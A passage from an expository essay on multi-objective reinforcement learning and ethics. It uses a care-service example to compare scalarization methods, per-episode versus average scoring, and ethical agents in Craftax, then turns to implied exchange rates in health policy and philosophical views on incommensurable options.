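No deterministic policy dominates the one at (10, 2.5), so it resembles B. Once the agent may randomize, the front consists of two straight edges with the other three points as corners, and every point between corners requires a stochastic policy. These stochastic policies are optimal only at two exact weights, 1/6 for one edge and 1/2 for the other, and the slightest error in either weight selects a corner instead. Even at the exact weight, all the policies on that edge tie, and the algorithm may return any of them. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favor deterministic policies, which makes the mixtures even harder to find.

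Lu and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for randomness to every objective, which bends the straight edges into a curve. Each choice of weights then has a single best value vector, which shifts gradually as the weights change. If the bonus in a single choice between A and C is twice the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities, then the probability of choosing A is 0.5 at a welfare weight of 0.5, 0.60 at 0.55, and 0.69 at 0.6. The method performed better than two earlier ones on four simulated robot tasks, although too large a bonus lowered its performance. For an ethical agent, the bonus also has a moral drawback, because it makes the agent sometimes choose the lower-scoring option for a reason unrelated to either moral objective. At a weight of 0.6, A scores 6.8 and C scores 5.2, but the service would still follow C almost a third of the time.

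Chebyshev scalarization gives finer control without such a bonus. With the ideal point at (10, 10) and a weight of w on welfare, the best mixture of A and C follows A with probability w, because the two weighted shortfalls are then equal and any change would increase one of them. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). All mixtures of these actions score the same under equal linear weights, but changing the Chebyshev weights changes which mixture is best.

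### Whether learning algorithms find these policies

Chebyshev scalarization can select any policy on the front, but a learning algorithm that uses it may still fail to find most of them. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares three methods. Two use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. One of these chooses actions by a linear score and the other by a Chebyshev score. Each learns one policy per run, so Shah and Jeewa repeated the training with different weights, in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 settings for two objectives and 64 for three. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, keeps sets of undominated value vectors and learns many policies in one run. All results are averages over 10 trials.

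On a concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, with 400,000 training steps, the results were as follows:

| | Complete front | Linear | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Hypervolume | 801.84 | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 |

Linear weights found only the two ends of the front, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as expected from the front's shape. Those two policies account for 97% of the possible hypervolume, so a designer who looked only at hypervolume could miss that linear weights found none of the compromises between speed and treasure.

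The poor result for the Chebyshev method is consistent with the proof that each policy has some weights that select it. The proof concerns the total scores of complete policies, while the algorithm applies the formula to its estimates for single actions. Chebyshev scores do not add up from one step to the next, so the action with the best score might not belong to the policy with the best total. Eleven evenly spaced weights may also miss some policies. Shah and Jeewa also found that both scalarized methods discovered some solutions during training and then lost them.

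The ranking changed on Four-Room, a larger task in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes. Nobody knows its full front, and Pareto Q-learning needs too much memory to run on it. The results table lists 12 solutions for linear weights and 9 for the Chebyshev method after 800,000 steps, although the text gives 14 and 11. The linear solutions clustered around collecting one kind of shape, while the Chebyshev solutions were somewhat more varied. So a designer cannot assume that the method with better theoretical coverage will find more policies in practice.

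### Scoring the average and scoring each episode

The coin toss between A and C averages (6, 6), which dominates B, although neither A nor C dominates B alone. Whether the coin toss is better depends on whether the service applies its utility function before or after averaging the results.

Call one complete run of the task an episode, and let **G** be the vector of total scores in that episode. For a utility function f, there are two ways to score a policy:

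- f(E[**G**]) averages the scores over episodes and then applies f. Researchers call this the scalarized expected return.
- E[f(**G**)] applies f to each episode and then averages the results. This is the expected scalarized return.

Suppose f is the lower of the two scores, and that A, B and C always achieve exactly their expected scores.

| | Scores in each episode | Utility of the average | Average utility per episode |
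|---|---|---|---|
| B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Coin toss | (10, 2) or (2, 10) | 6 | 2 |

The coin toss looks better than B on average, but every episode is worse because one objective always ends up at 2. With linear weights the two methods agree, since the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. The choice between them therefore matters only if the designer does not use linear weights.

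Scoring each episode also removes the incentive to randomize between policies. The value of a random mixture is then the average of the values of its policies, so it can never exceed the value of the better one. Scoring the average outcome across episodes instead can make randomizing worthwhile. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies long-run average costs, a best policy under any strictly increasing scalarization mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

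An agent can sometimes get the benefit of a mixture without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third if the discount factor is above 0.5. If the care service could alternate weekly between A and C, it would score about (6.2, 5.8) at a discount factor of 0.9, assuming neither plan affects the next week's scores. This would beat B within a single episode. The service cannot alternate if, for example, A and C need nurses who live in different places.

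### When randomizing is acceptable

Ding and colleagues recommend scoring each episode when the aim is a good outcome every time. Patients weighing a treatment's chance of cure against its side effects care about their own results, and a good average across patients does not help those who do badly. But a commuter may reasonably choose the route that is faster on average despite occasional delays, because the same person experiences both the good and bad days.

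This makes frequent coin tosses easier for the care service to defend than a single one. If the service tosses every month for several years, each patient will probably spend similar amounts of time under A and C. If it tosses once and follows the result for years, outlying patients may go without adequate care throughout. Even frequent tosses are hard to justify when a missed visit does lasting harm.

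Fairness may also favor choosing by chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her for reasons of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives each a chance. If the claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, which gives the patient with the stronger claim a better chance but still gives the other some chance.

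Suppose the care service has one visit left and three patients whose claims have strengths 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A lottery in proportion to these claims gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Always choosing the strongest claim would leave two patients with no chance, and an equal lottery would ignore the differences between their claims. Jain and colleagues add that a program may misjudge claims. If its data contain few rural patients, it may underestimate their needs, and a lottery makes it less likely that it will repeatedly turn down the same people.

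The argument supports a lottery among patients better than it supports a coin toss between A and C. Broome's proposal concerns indivisible goods, such as a kidney, but the service can divide its nurses' time. B guarantees outlying patients some care, while the coin toss could leave all of them with very little. The service could adopt B and still use a weighted lottery to decide who gets the reserved visits.

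### Ethical agents judged episode by episode

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, August 2026) tested how much the choice between averages and individual episodes matters. The study used Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources and tries to survive. In one dilemma, the agent can get food easily by killing harmless animals such as cows, or it can farm plants. Each kill counts as a violation. An agent without ethical training killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes.

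The researchers compared four ways of discouraging violations:

- fixed penalties, which in some versions also ended the episode early;
- linear weights on the game score and the violations;
- a cap on the average number of violations, with a penalty that rises while the average exceeds the cap;
- a budget for each episode, beyond which the game score no longer counts.

An agent needs information about what has already happened in an episode to follow a per-episode budget. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose objective is to maximize the lower of its two total scores. It can earn (4, 4) or (0, 5) on its last step. If it has (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4), but if it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5). Singh and colleagues therefore gave the budget agent its running totals as an extra input. They gave the same input to an agent with linear weights, which still behaved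 like the other linear agents. This suggests that the budget agent's results came from its objective rather than the extra information.

All four methods traced the same curve of average game score against average violations. Both averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so linear weights can reach the best combinations. The methods differed within episodes. The table compares three agents with similar game scores over about 2,400 episodes each.

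| Agent | Average game score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Cap on the average | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weights | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues describe the comparison as generous to linear weights because the linearly weighted agent had a higher game score. But that agent also committed violations almost twice as often, so its bad episodes partly reflect a looser trade-off. The budget and cap agents are easier to compare because their averages nearly match, and the difference between them is small. It was much larger in a second dilemma, where cutting more than eight units of wood counted as a violation. There, the budget agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared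 with 55% for the cap agent. The evidence comes from a single game with three training runs per setting, and one run in the wood dilemma failed.

The budget of one also lets the agent kill once in every episode. A stricter version with no allowance almost eliminated killing, but it scored 30.9 in the game, compared with 37.1 for the agent without ethical training. The researchers chose the budget by hand, so it is a moral judgement, as a weight would be.

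Singh and colleagues accept averages for constraints such as a power budget, where low use at one time makes up for high use at another. The care service could average fuel use this way but not neglect, because a patient whom the nurses missed in March gains nothing from another patient's extra visit in June.

The per-episode budget and the Chebyshev formula that selects B are both scalarizations, because each turns the game score and the violations into a single number. The fact that linear weights miss some policies is therefore a reason to reject linear weights, but not all scalarization. A designer who already knows that B is the right policy can write a function that selects it, and would need some other reason to keep the whole front.

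## Whether acting on one policy implies a utility function

A service that keeps the whole front still has to run one policy in the end. A common objection to Pareto-based agents holds that this last step already amounts to scalarization, whatever the designer did before it. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent must act, so it must follow some policy.
2. Following a policy realizes exactly one of the available value vectors.
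3. Taking that vector when others were available ranks it at least as high as each of them.
4. A utility function, which gives higher numbers to higher-ranked options, can represent any such ranking.

It follows that whoever chose the policy has a utility function over value vectors, which is a scalarization.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the objection comes from what Roijers and colleagues call the utility-based approach, which assumes that whoever selects a policy scalarizes, perhaps without noticing. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) restates the position that the utility a user gets from a policy is scalar, even if nobody can write it down when the agent has to learn.

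The utility-based approach is compatible with Pareto fronts. If a designer knows only that the user's utility function is strictly increasing, and the agent may not randomize, the approach gives a reason to keep every value vector on the front. If the designer did not know that the function was strictly increasing, they could not discard D. Used this way, the premise helps the designer decide which policies to compute. The objection draws a stronger conclusion from it, that a Pareto-based agent has an unacknowledged trade-off of its own.

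### Acting, taking and ranking

The first two premises are hard to deny. A policy in the broadest sense can depend on everything the agent knows, so an agent that changes plans every month or tosses coins still follows one. Doing nothing is also a policy. If the care agent stops scheduling until a committee agrees, no patient gets a visit, and that outcome has its own welfare and fairness scores. The agent can hand the decision to a person, but then the objection applies to the person. Each policy also has exactly one value vector.

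The third premise depends on what "ranks" means. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favor. If ranking A at least as high as C only means being disposed to take A when C is available, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion adds little to the fact that the agent took A. If it means judging A to be at least as good, the premise needs an argument, because the manager who runs A because it comes first in the alphabet has made no such judgement. Some of the objection's appeal comes from readers accepting the premise in the first sense and the conclusion in the second.

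Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a way of deciding that separates the two senses. First, a separate procedure for each value scores the options. A second stage then ranks the options but may leave some pairs unranked. A third stage picks an action even if the ranking is incomplete. They propose this as a model of human decisions and suggest multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to implement it. The third stage can therefore pick A over C even if the second stage left them unranked. An observer who sees only the choice cannot distinguish this system from one that ranked A above C, so behavior alone cannot show whether the third premise is true.

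The fourth premise is true if the ranking is complete and consistent and there are finitely many options, because one can number the options from lowest to highest. But the choice of A does not establish a complete ranking. Even if it shows that A ranks at least as high as B, C and D, it does not show how those three compare with each other.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) allows for decision makers who leave some options unranked. Representing them requires a set of probabilities and utility functions instead of one of each. One option then ranks above another only if it scores higher under every member of the set. Suppose the care committee accepts welfare weights of both 0.4 and 0.6. A scores 5.2 under the first and 6.8 under the second, while C scores 6.8 and 5.2, so the committee ranks neither above the other. It can still run A. An observer can then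 find a single utility function that fits this choice, but that function would add a comparison the committee never made.

### How little one choice reveals

Anyone can describe any behavior, even never doing anything, as utility maximization by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps the person likes apples more than oranges, but a function that rewards exactly this sequence of purchases fits equally well.

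The freedom to define outcomes makes the description even easier. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between two lung cancer treatments. One group read how many patients out of 100 would survive, and the other read how many would die.

| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: alive | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Surgery: dead | 10 | 32 | 66 |
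| Radiation: alive | 100 | 77 | 22 |
| Radiation: dead | 0 | 23 | 78 |

The two descriptions are equivalent, but 18% chose radiation in the first group and 44% in the second. Blume and colleagues show that someone whose choice changes with the description can still count as maximizing expected utility, even though the change looks like a clear failure to maximize any fixed utility, if the person does not recognize "34 alive" and "66 dead" as the same fact. Their theorem requires the person's preferences to satisfy certain axioms, so it does not cover every pattern of choice. But if an observer may decide afterwards what counted as an outcome for the agent, very few choices rule out a utility function.

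The objection becomes more informative if we allow only strictly increasing functions of welfare and fairness. No such function ranks D first when B is available. But for every policy on the front, some strictly increasing function, such as the Chebyshev formula with a small extra term, ranks it first. So for a single choice among finitely many policies, maximizing some strictly increasing function is equivalent to not choosing a dominated policy. A Pareto-based designer already accepts that condition, so the objection adds nothing new about the agent when applied to one choice.

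### Implied weights

Linear functions narrow things down further. As we saw, running A fits any welfare weight w of at least 0.5.

| Policy chosen | Welfare weights that fit | A nonlinear function that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | Welfare squared plus fairness |
| B | None | The lower of the two scores |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | Welfare plus fairness squared |
| D | None | None that is strictly increasing |

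At a weight of 0.5, a point of fairness is worth the same as a point of welfare. If the chooser's utility function is linear, choosing A therefore implies that a point of fairness is worth at most one point of welfare. It does not imply an exact weight, such as the 0.7 a manager might have entered.

The range depends on which alternatives the service had. Suppose a policy with scores (8, 5) had also been available. Running A would then mean giving up 3 points of fairness for 2 points of welfare, which fits only welfare weights of 0.6 or more. An observer who doesn't know about this alternative will infer too wide a range, and one who wrongly believes it was available will infer too narrow a range.

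No linear weights make B the best choice. In the example of the mining company that prefers a site with two minerals, Roijers and colleagues conclude that the owner uses a nonlinear function, "implicitly or explicitly". But many nonlinear functions fit the choice of B. Ranking the policies by the lower of their two scores puts B first, and so does ranking them by welfare multiplied by fairness, which gives 25 for B, 20 for A and for C, and 16 for D. Suppose someone proposes a new policy with scores (8, 4). It has a higher product than B (32 against 25) but a lower minimum (4 against 5), so the committee's vote for B doesn't show which of the two policies it would choose.

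### When several choices fit no function

The objection becomes testable when there is more than one choice. Suppose the service runs A this year although C is available. Next year, better routes turn A into A+ = (11, 3), and the service runs C instead. Each choice is on its year's front, because C is fairer than either A or A+. But no strictly increasing function f fits both choices. The first requires f(A) ≥ f(C) and the second requires f(C) ≥ f(A+), so f(A) ≥ f(A+). This contradicts f(A+) > f(A), which must hold because A+ is better than A on both objectives.

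If the scores from the two years are added together, the service has also done worse on both objectives than it could have. A followed by C gives a total of (12, 12), while C followed by A+ would have given (13, 13).

A utility function that changes from year to year, with more weight on welfare at first and more on fairness later, could fit the service's choices. The service may have a reason to change the weights, since patients in outlying areas seem to be due a better year after a bad one. But choosing C and then A+ would also have taken turns, and would have scored one point more on each objective. A better defence is that nobody knew about A+ in the first year, so choosing A was not an avoidable mistake, although the service's choices still fit no single function of the two scores.

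### How separate choices can waste welfare and fairness

The objection is strongest when an agent makes several decisions whose results add up. Suppose the care service must also decide how to deliver medicines, and both decisions use the same scales, so the service can add the scores. E = (9, 3) concentrates on quick deliveries in town, and F = (3, 12) sends vans to every village. Neither dominates the other.

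One committee chooses C for the visits, and another chooses E for the deliveries. Choosing C implies a welfare weight w of at most 0.5. E's weighted score is 3 + 6w and F's is 12 − 9w, so choosing E implies a weight of at least 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions.

| | With E | With F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19, 5 | 13, 14 |
| B | 14, 8 | 8, 17 |
| C | 11, 13 | 5, 22 |
| D | 13, 7 | 7, 16 |

Each committee chose an option on the Pareto front of its own decision, but their choices, C and E, together give (11, 13), which is dominated by the (13, 14) that A and F give. Moving from C to A gains 8 points of welfare and loses 8 of fairness. Moving from E to F loses 6 points of welfare and gains 9 of fairness. Making both changes leaves the service with 2 more points of welfare and 1 more of fairness.

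*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the general argument with a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses, which saves an expected 100 lives, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves 3, or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child. If he declines to save a life for $100,000 in one department but spends $1 million to save one in another, moving the money would save more people. To avoid this waste, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even though he does not care about money.

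The same essay extends the argument to several kinds of benefit. Robert may value a child's life more than an old person's. But if he trades old people's lives for children's at one rate and back again at a worse one, he could have saved more people in one age group without saving fewer in the other.

Robert need not have a price per life in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Options that come in large units also complicate the argument. With $4 million left, he may have to spend it all on saving 8 lives because he cannot afford to save 15 for $5 million, even though that would cost less per life.

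The care service has the same problem with large units. Its combined front contains five totals: A with E, A with F, B with E, B with F, and C with F. Choosing any of them avoids the waste, but no linear weights make either of the two totals with B the best. So the service can avoid dominated totals without acting on a common exchange rate between welfare and fairness.

This escape disappears if the attainable totals form a convex set, for instance because the service can divide its resources as finely as it likes. Every undominated total then has a supporting line, so it is best for some linear weights. A total's weighted score is the sum of its parts' weighted scores, so a total can be best only if each part is best under the same weights. Every decision therefore uses the same exchange rate.

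Even a few extra decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose the service runs visits in two identical districts. Choosing B in both gives a total of (10, 10), while choosing A in one and C in the other gives (12, 12). B is on the Pareto front when the service considers one district, but choosing B in both is dominated when it considers the two together.

All of this assumes that the scores can be added, which is plausible for health benefits but less so for fairness. Villagers who lose out on both visits and deliveries are worse off than if a different group lost out each time, and the sum of two fairness scores may not reflect the difference. The people in the district that gets A can also object that extra fairness in the other district does nothing for them. For objectives like these, a dominated total need not mean that anyone has wasted anything. The service would have to give the combined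 plan a single fairness score instead.

Where the scores do add up, a Pareto-based agent should compute one front for the whole plan rather than choose separately from several fronts. The objection is right that, if the attainable set is convex, whichever total the agent chooses will imply a common exchange rate. But the front doesn't determine that rate, so the committee can choose among whole plans without first agreeing on a weight. Philosophers who write about money pumps discuss a separate problem, which is how an agent without a complete ranking can avoid such losses when it makes its choices one after another.

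### What life-saving programs pay for a year of life

Governments make many separate decisions that trade money for years of life, and researchers have looked for waste in them. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000, but some measures saved more money than they cost and others cost more than $10 billion.

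| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

At the median costs, the money that saves one life-year through toxin control would save about 147 through medicine. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the same total spending could save 60,200 more lives a year if it went to the most cost-effective measures. This resembles the case of C and E, but on a national scale.

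But a measure's cost implies a value for life only if somebody chose to pay it. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked which measures had taken effect. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study concerned toxins, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. No agency had even proposed the most expensive one, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at a supposed $99 billion per life-year. An agency that declines to spend $99 billion on a year of life shows only that it values the year at less than that, which is compatible with paying $19,000 elsewhere.

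The follow-up study has a similar problem. It covered 90 environmental measures, of which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had implemented 11. Tengs stated that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures. Heinzerling infers that it treated at least 59 rules the EPA had not issued as if someone were paying for them, and so reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that experts had said some measures might be in use without a rule. Heinzerling finds this implausible, because firms rarely take on large costs when most of the benefits go to others.

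Heinzerling also objects that the calculations leave out every benefit except lives saved. If a rule protects rivers as well as people, ignoring the rivers makes it look like an expensive way to save people. D looked pointless for the same reason until we added continuity of care. An implied exchange rate is therefore reliable only if the observer has listed the relevant objectives.

A newer study, *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), avoids the first of these problems because it concerns drugs that patients actually received. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new drugs the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. From 2000 to 2020, its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The study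 compared this limit with evidence that the NHS's existing services produce a QALY for about £15,000.

They estimated that the new drugs they studied cost an additional £75.1 billion over the period and produced 3.75 million QALYs. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 5 million QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, so patients as a whole lost about 1.25 million. The median cost per QALY ranged from £6,478 for drugs against infections to £30,000 for cancer drugs.

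The size of the loss depends on the £15,000 figure. If existing services needed £30,000 to produce a QALY, the new drugs would have improved health overall. The researchers also had to fill gaps where NICE had redacted data. Part of the difference is deliberate, because NICE gives extra priority to some patients with greater unmet needs. If a year of life matters more for these patients, a plain count of QALYs omits a moral objective, and the higher price may not be wasteful. Naci and colleagues answer that surveys have found no public support for such priority, and that the patients who lose out may have similar needs.

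NICE has since raised its threshold. The drug industry's trade association reported in November 2026 that access to new medicines had improved (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The 15,000 estimate counts only patients who could gain. If the NHS can still produce a QALY for £15,000, other patients lose two QALYs for each one it buys at £30,000.

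### Who bears the exchange rate

The objection makes a descriptive claim, that an observer can model the agent as maximizing some function, and a claim about accountability, that people gain and lose at some exchange rate whether or not the agent represents one. The descriptive claim is nearly trivial for a single choice and may be false for many choices taken together. The accountability claim can be true even when the descriptive claim tells us nothing about how the agent works.

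Suppose the care service runs A instead of C, which gives it 8 more points of welfare and 8 fewer points of fairness. A patient who lives an hour's drive away gets fewer visits, however the manager made the choice. The manager has traded fairness for welfare even though nobody used a weight.

Institutions have reasons to avoid stating such rates. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes an experiment from 2000 in which people read about a man choosing between a child's transplant and other hospital needs. Most were angry with him for even considering the choice. But the other needs included better equipment, which can also save lives, so refusing to consider it would not have protected everyone.

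In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered its earlier valuations too uncertain. Two years earlier, it had estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

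Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported the uncertainty of its health estimates for decades. They add that it still gives figures for industry's costs, which are also uncertain, and that its new analysis has only six lines on that uncertainty. Carrier Management (2026) quotes W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks. In his view, the agency now assigns a value of zero to the lives it expects to save.

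Viscusi is right if officials base their decision only on the amounts in the analysis, because preventing an unpriced death then adds nothing to the case for a rule. But officials may still consider deaths without pricing them, and Hubbell and Krupnick note that the law often prevents officials from basing decisions on these estimates. The rate that people bear depends on the decision itself. If an agency rejects a rule that would cost $1 billion and prevent 200 deaths, and nothing else is at stake, it has declined to prevent deaths at $5 million each. This is true whether the agency valued a life at $10 million in its report, valued it at zero, or gave no value.

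One can also count lives without pricing them. A Pareto front would show the expected deaths next to the costs and leave the comparison to the reader. Hubbell and Krupnick report that the EPA has decided to stop quantifying the health benefits as well, although it will still estimate emissions. That decision removes an objective, which a Pareto-based designer has no reason to do.

A designer who wants to be accountable can publish the available policies along with the one the agent follows. Those affected can then work out what they lost through the choice and check whether different decisions used conflicting trade-off rates. Naci and colleagues suggest something similar for drugs. They would describe NICE's 2010 recommendation of a treatment for advanced stomach cancer, at £43,206 per QALY, as giving up 2.88 QALYs elsewhere for each one gained. In LSE's *More health lost than gained from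 NHS new medicine spending*, the researchers recommend explaining such trade-offs more clearly to patients and the public.

An exchange rate still doesn't justify a choice because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a utility function contains no information about the reasons for a trade-off. The patient an hour away could learn from the service's figures that it traded 8 points of fairness for 8 points of welfare. If the manager chose A after hearing from patients in both places, the patient may disagree with the manager's reasons. If the manager chose A because it came first alphabetically, the rate is the same, but the patient can complain that there were no reasons for the trade-off.

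## Whether Pareto-incomparable means morally incomparable

A patient who loses visits because the manager picked A alphabetically can complain that nobody had a reason to prefer A to C. The fact that neither policy dominates the other doesn't show that there was no such reason to find, because dominance only compares scores one objective at a time. Suppose another policy scores (100, 1.9). It doesn't dominate A, because A is fairer by a tenth of a point, but it delivers ten times the welfare, and almost anyone who cares about both objectives would call it better. Two policies can therefore both be on a Pareto front even though one is clearly the better choice.

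### What may hold between two undominated options

When neither of two options dominates the other, any of these relations may hold between them:

- One is better all things considered, as (100, 1.9) is better than A.
- They are equally good. A committee that is sure the welfare weight should be exactly 0.5 would say this of A and C, which then both score 6.
- They are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.
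- They are on a par, a relation proposed by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Options on a par can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good.

Parity is a special case of incommensurability as defined here, but authors use these terms differently. Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), calls things incommensurable when no common unit measures them. Options that are incommensurable in that sense can still be easy to rank. For example, no unit measures how much a lifetime achievement and an apple pie each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more.

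The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) presents Chang's argument for parity, in which she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Other philosophers have questioned the argument, which assumes that many such small changes can never add up to make comparable things incomparable.

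### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use small improvements to distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. We can apply the test to A+, the improved version of A with scores (11, 3):

1. The committee judges that neither A nor C is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. The committee judges that A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C, so A+ would be better than C. This contradicts the third step.

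A and C are therefore not equally good. A committee with a fixed weight of 0.5 would reject the third step, because A+ scores 7 and C scores 6.

Wang applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, he would probably still be torn. If the options had been equally good, that slight improvement would have decided the choice in favor of fighting.

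A minority of philosophers reply that in such choices one option is better, or the options are equally good, but the chooser does not know which. The test cannot rule this out, as the care service example shows. Suppose the correct welfare weight is 0.42 but nobody knows it. Then C scores 6.64, A+ 6.36 and A 5.36, so C is better than both. A committee unsure of the weight might still decline to rank either A or A+ against C, and its answers would match those of a committee facing incommensurable options.

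Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. Nobody knows better than you how they taste to you, so a missing fact can't explain your judgment. Chang makes the same point about choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

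Nobody has this kind of authority over how much fairness matters to a whole district. Chang argues that in such cases we can be practically certain that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, even if we do not know it for sure. But *Hard Choices* says that practical certainty requires more confidence when more is at stake, so it is harder to reach in life-and-death moral choices than in choices between desserts.

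John Broome and others suggest instead that "better" is vague. It may be neither true nor false that A+ is better than C, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. The third step of the test would then not be strictly true. Like the incommensurability view, this one denies that there is a correct answer for the committee to discover.

### Picking an option and preferring it

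Wang distinguishes picking an option, which means taking it while still preferring neither, from resolving a hard choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation without learning new facts. Wang thinks a coin toss is a perfectly good way to choose between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A coin toss would seem an unsuitable way for Sartre's student to decide. If he thought it over and decided to fight, he would also have settled what kind of person he was going to be.

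Philosophers disagree about whether a choice without a decisive reason makes sense to the person who makes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that reason makes both options eligible and the will then chooses between them. Donald Regan objects that a decision without an adequate reason would be "something that happened to the agent rather than something she did". Chang holds that people can create a reason by committing to one option.

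On the first and third views, the manager can run A without having judged it at least as good as C, contrary to the argument that acting on a policy implies a utility function. Whether picking was acceptable is a separate question that depends partly on the stakes. When a manager sets visits for a whole district, the stakes are closer to those Sartre's student faces than to those a tourist faces.

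### Why the front does not reveal the relation

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Wang argues that a Pareto front cannot identify incommensurable options. First, an undominated option can be far worse than another. If the objectives include having a piece of cake, then preventing the Holocaust and having the cake are both Pareto-optimal, although nobody would find the choice hard. Second, equally good options can also both be undominated. Neither of two bundles, 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, dominates the other, but one shopper may be indifferent between them while another finds them incommensurable.

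Three committees could likewise look at the same front for the care service and disagree about A and C. A committee with a welfare weight of 0.7 thinks A is better, one with a weight of 0.5 thinks they are equally good, and one that accepts several weights may find them incommensurable. All three have the same value vectors, so no calculation from those vectors alone could show which committee is right.

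Scalarizing afterwards does not help either, since a single scoring function always ranks one option higher or ties them. Wang also rejects a proposal to use the agent's indecision as a signal that a choice is hard. An agent may give A and C equal probabilities because it is uncertain or because they are equally good, so equal probabilities do not show that the choice is hard.

Wang acknowledges that designers do not intend a Pareto front to determine which option to choose. They usually use it to discard dominated options, and it works well for that. The mistake is to treat the remaining options as a moral tie or a moral dilemma.

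The argument applies to agents built as optimizers, but not to every method for handling several criteria. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a simplified version of ELECTRE III, a decision-analysis method that can return "incomparable" as a result distinct from "equal". One option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on enough criteria and is not too far behind on any. Two options are incomparable if neither counts as at least as good as the other.

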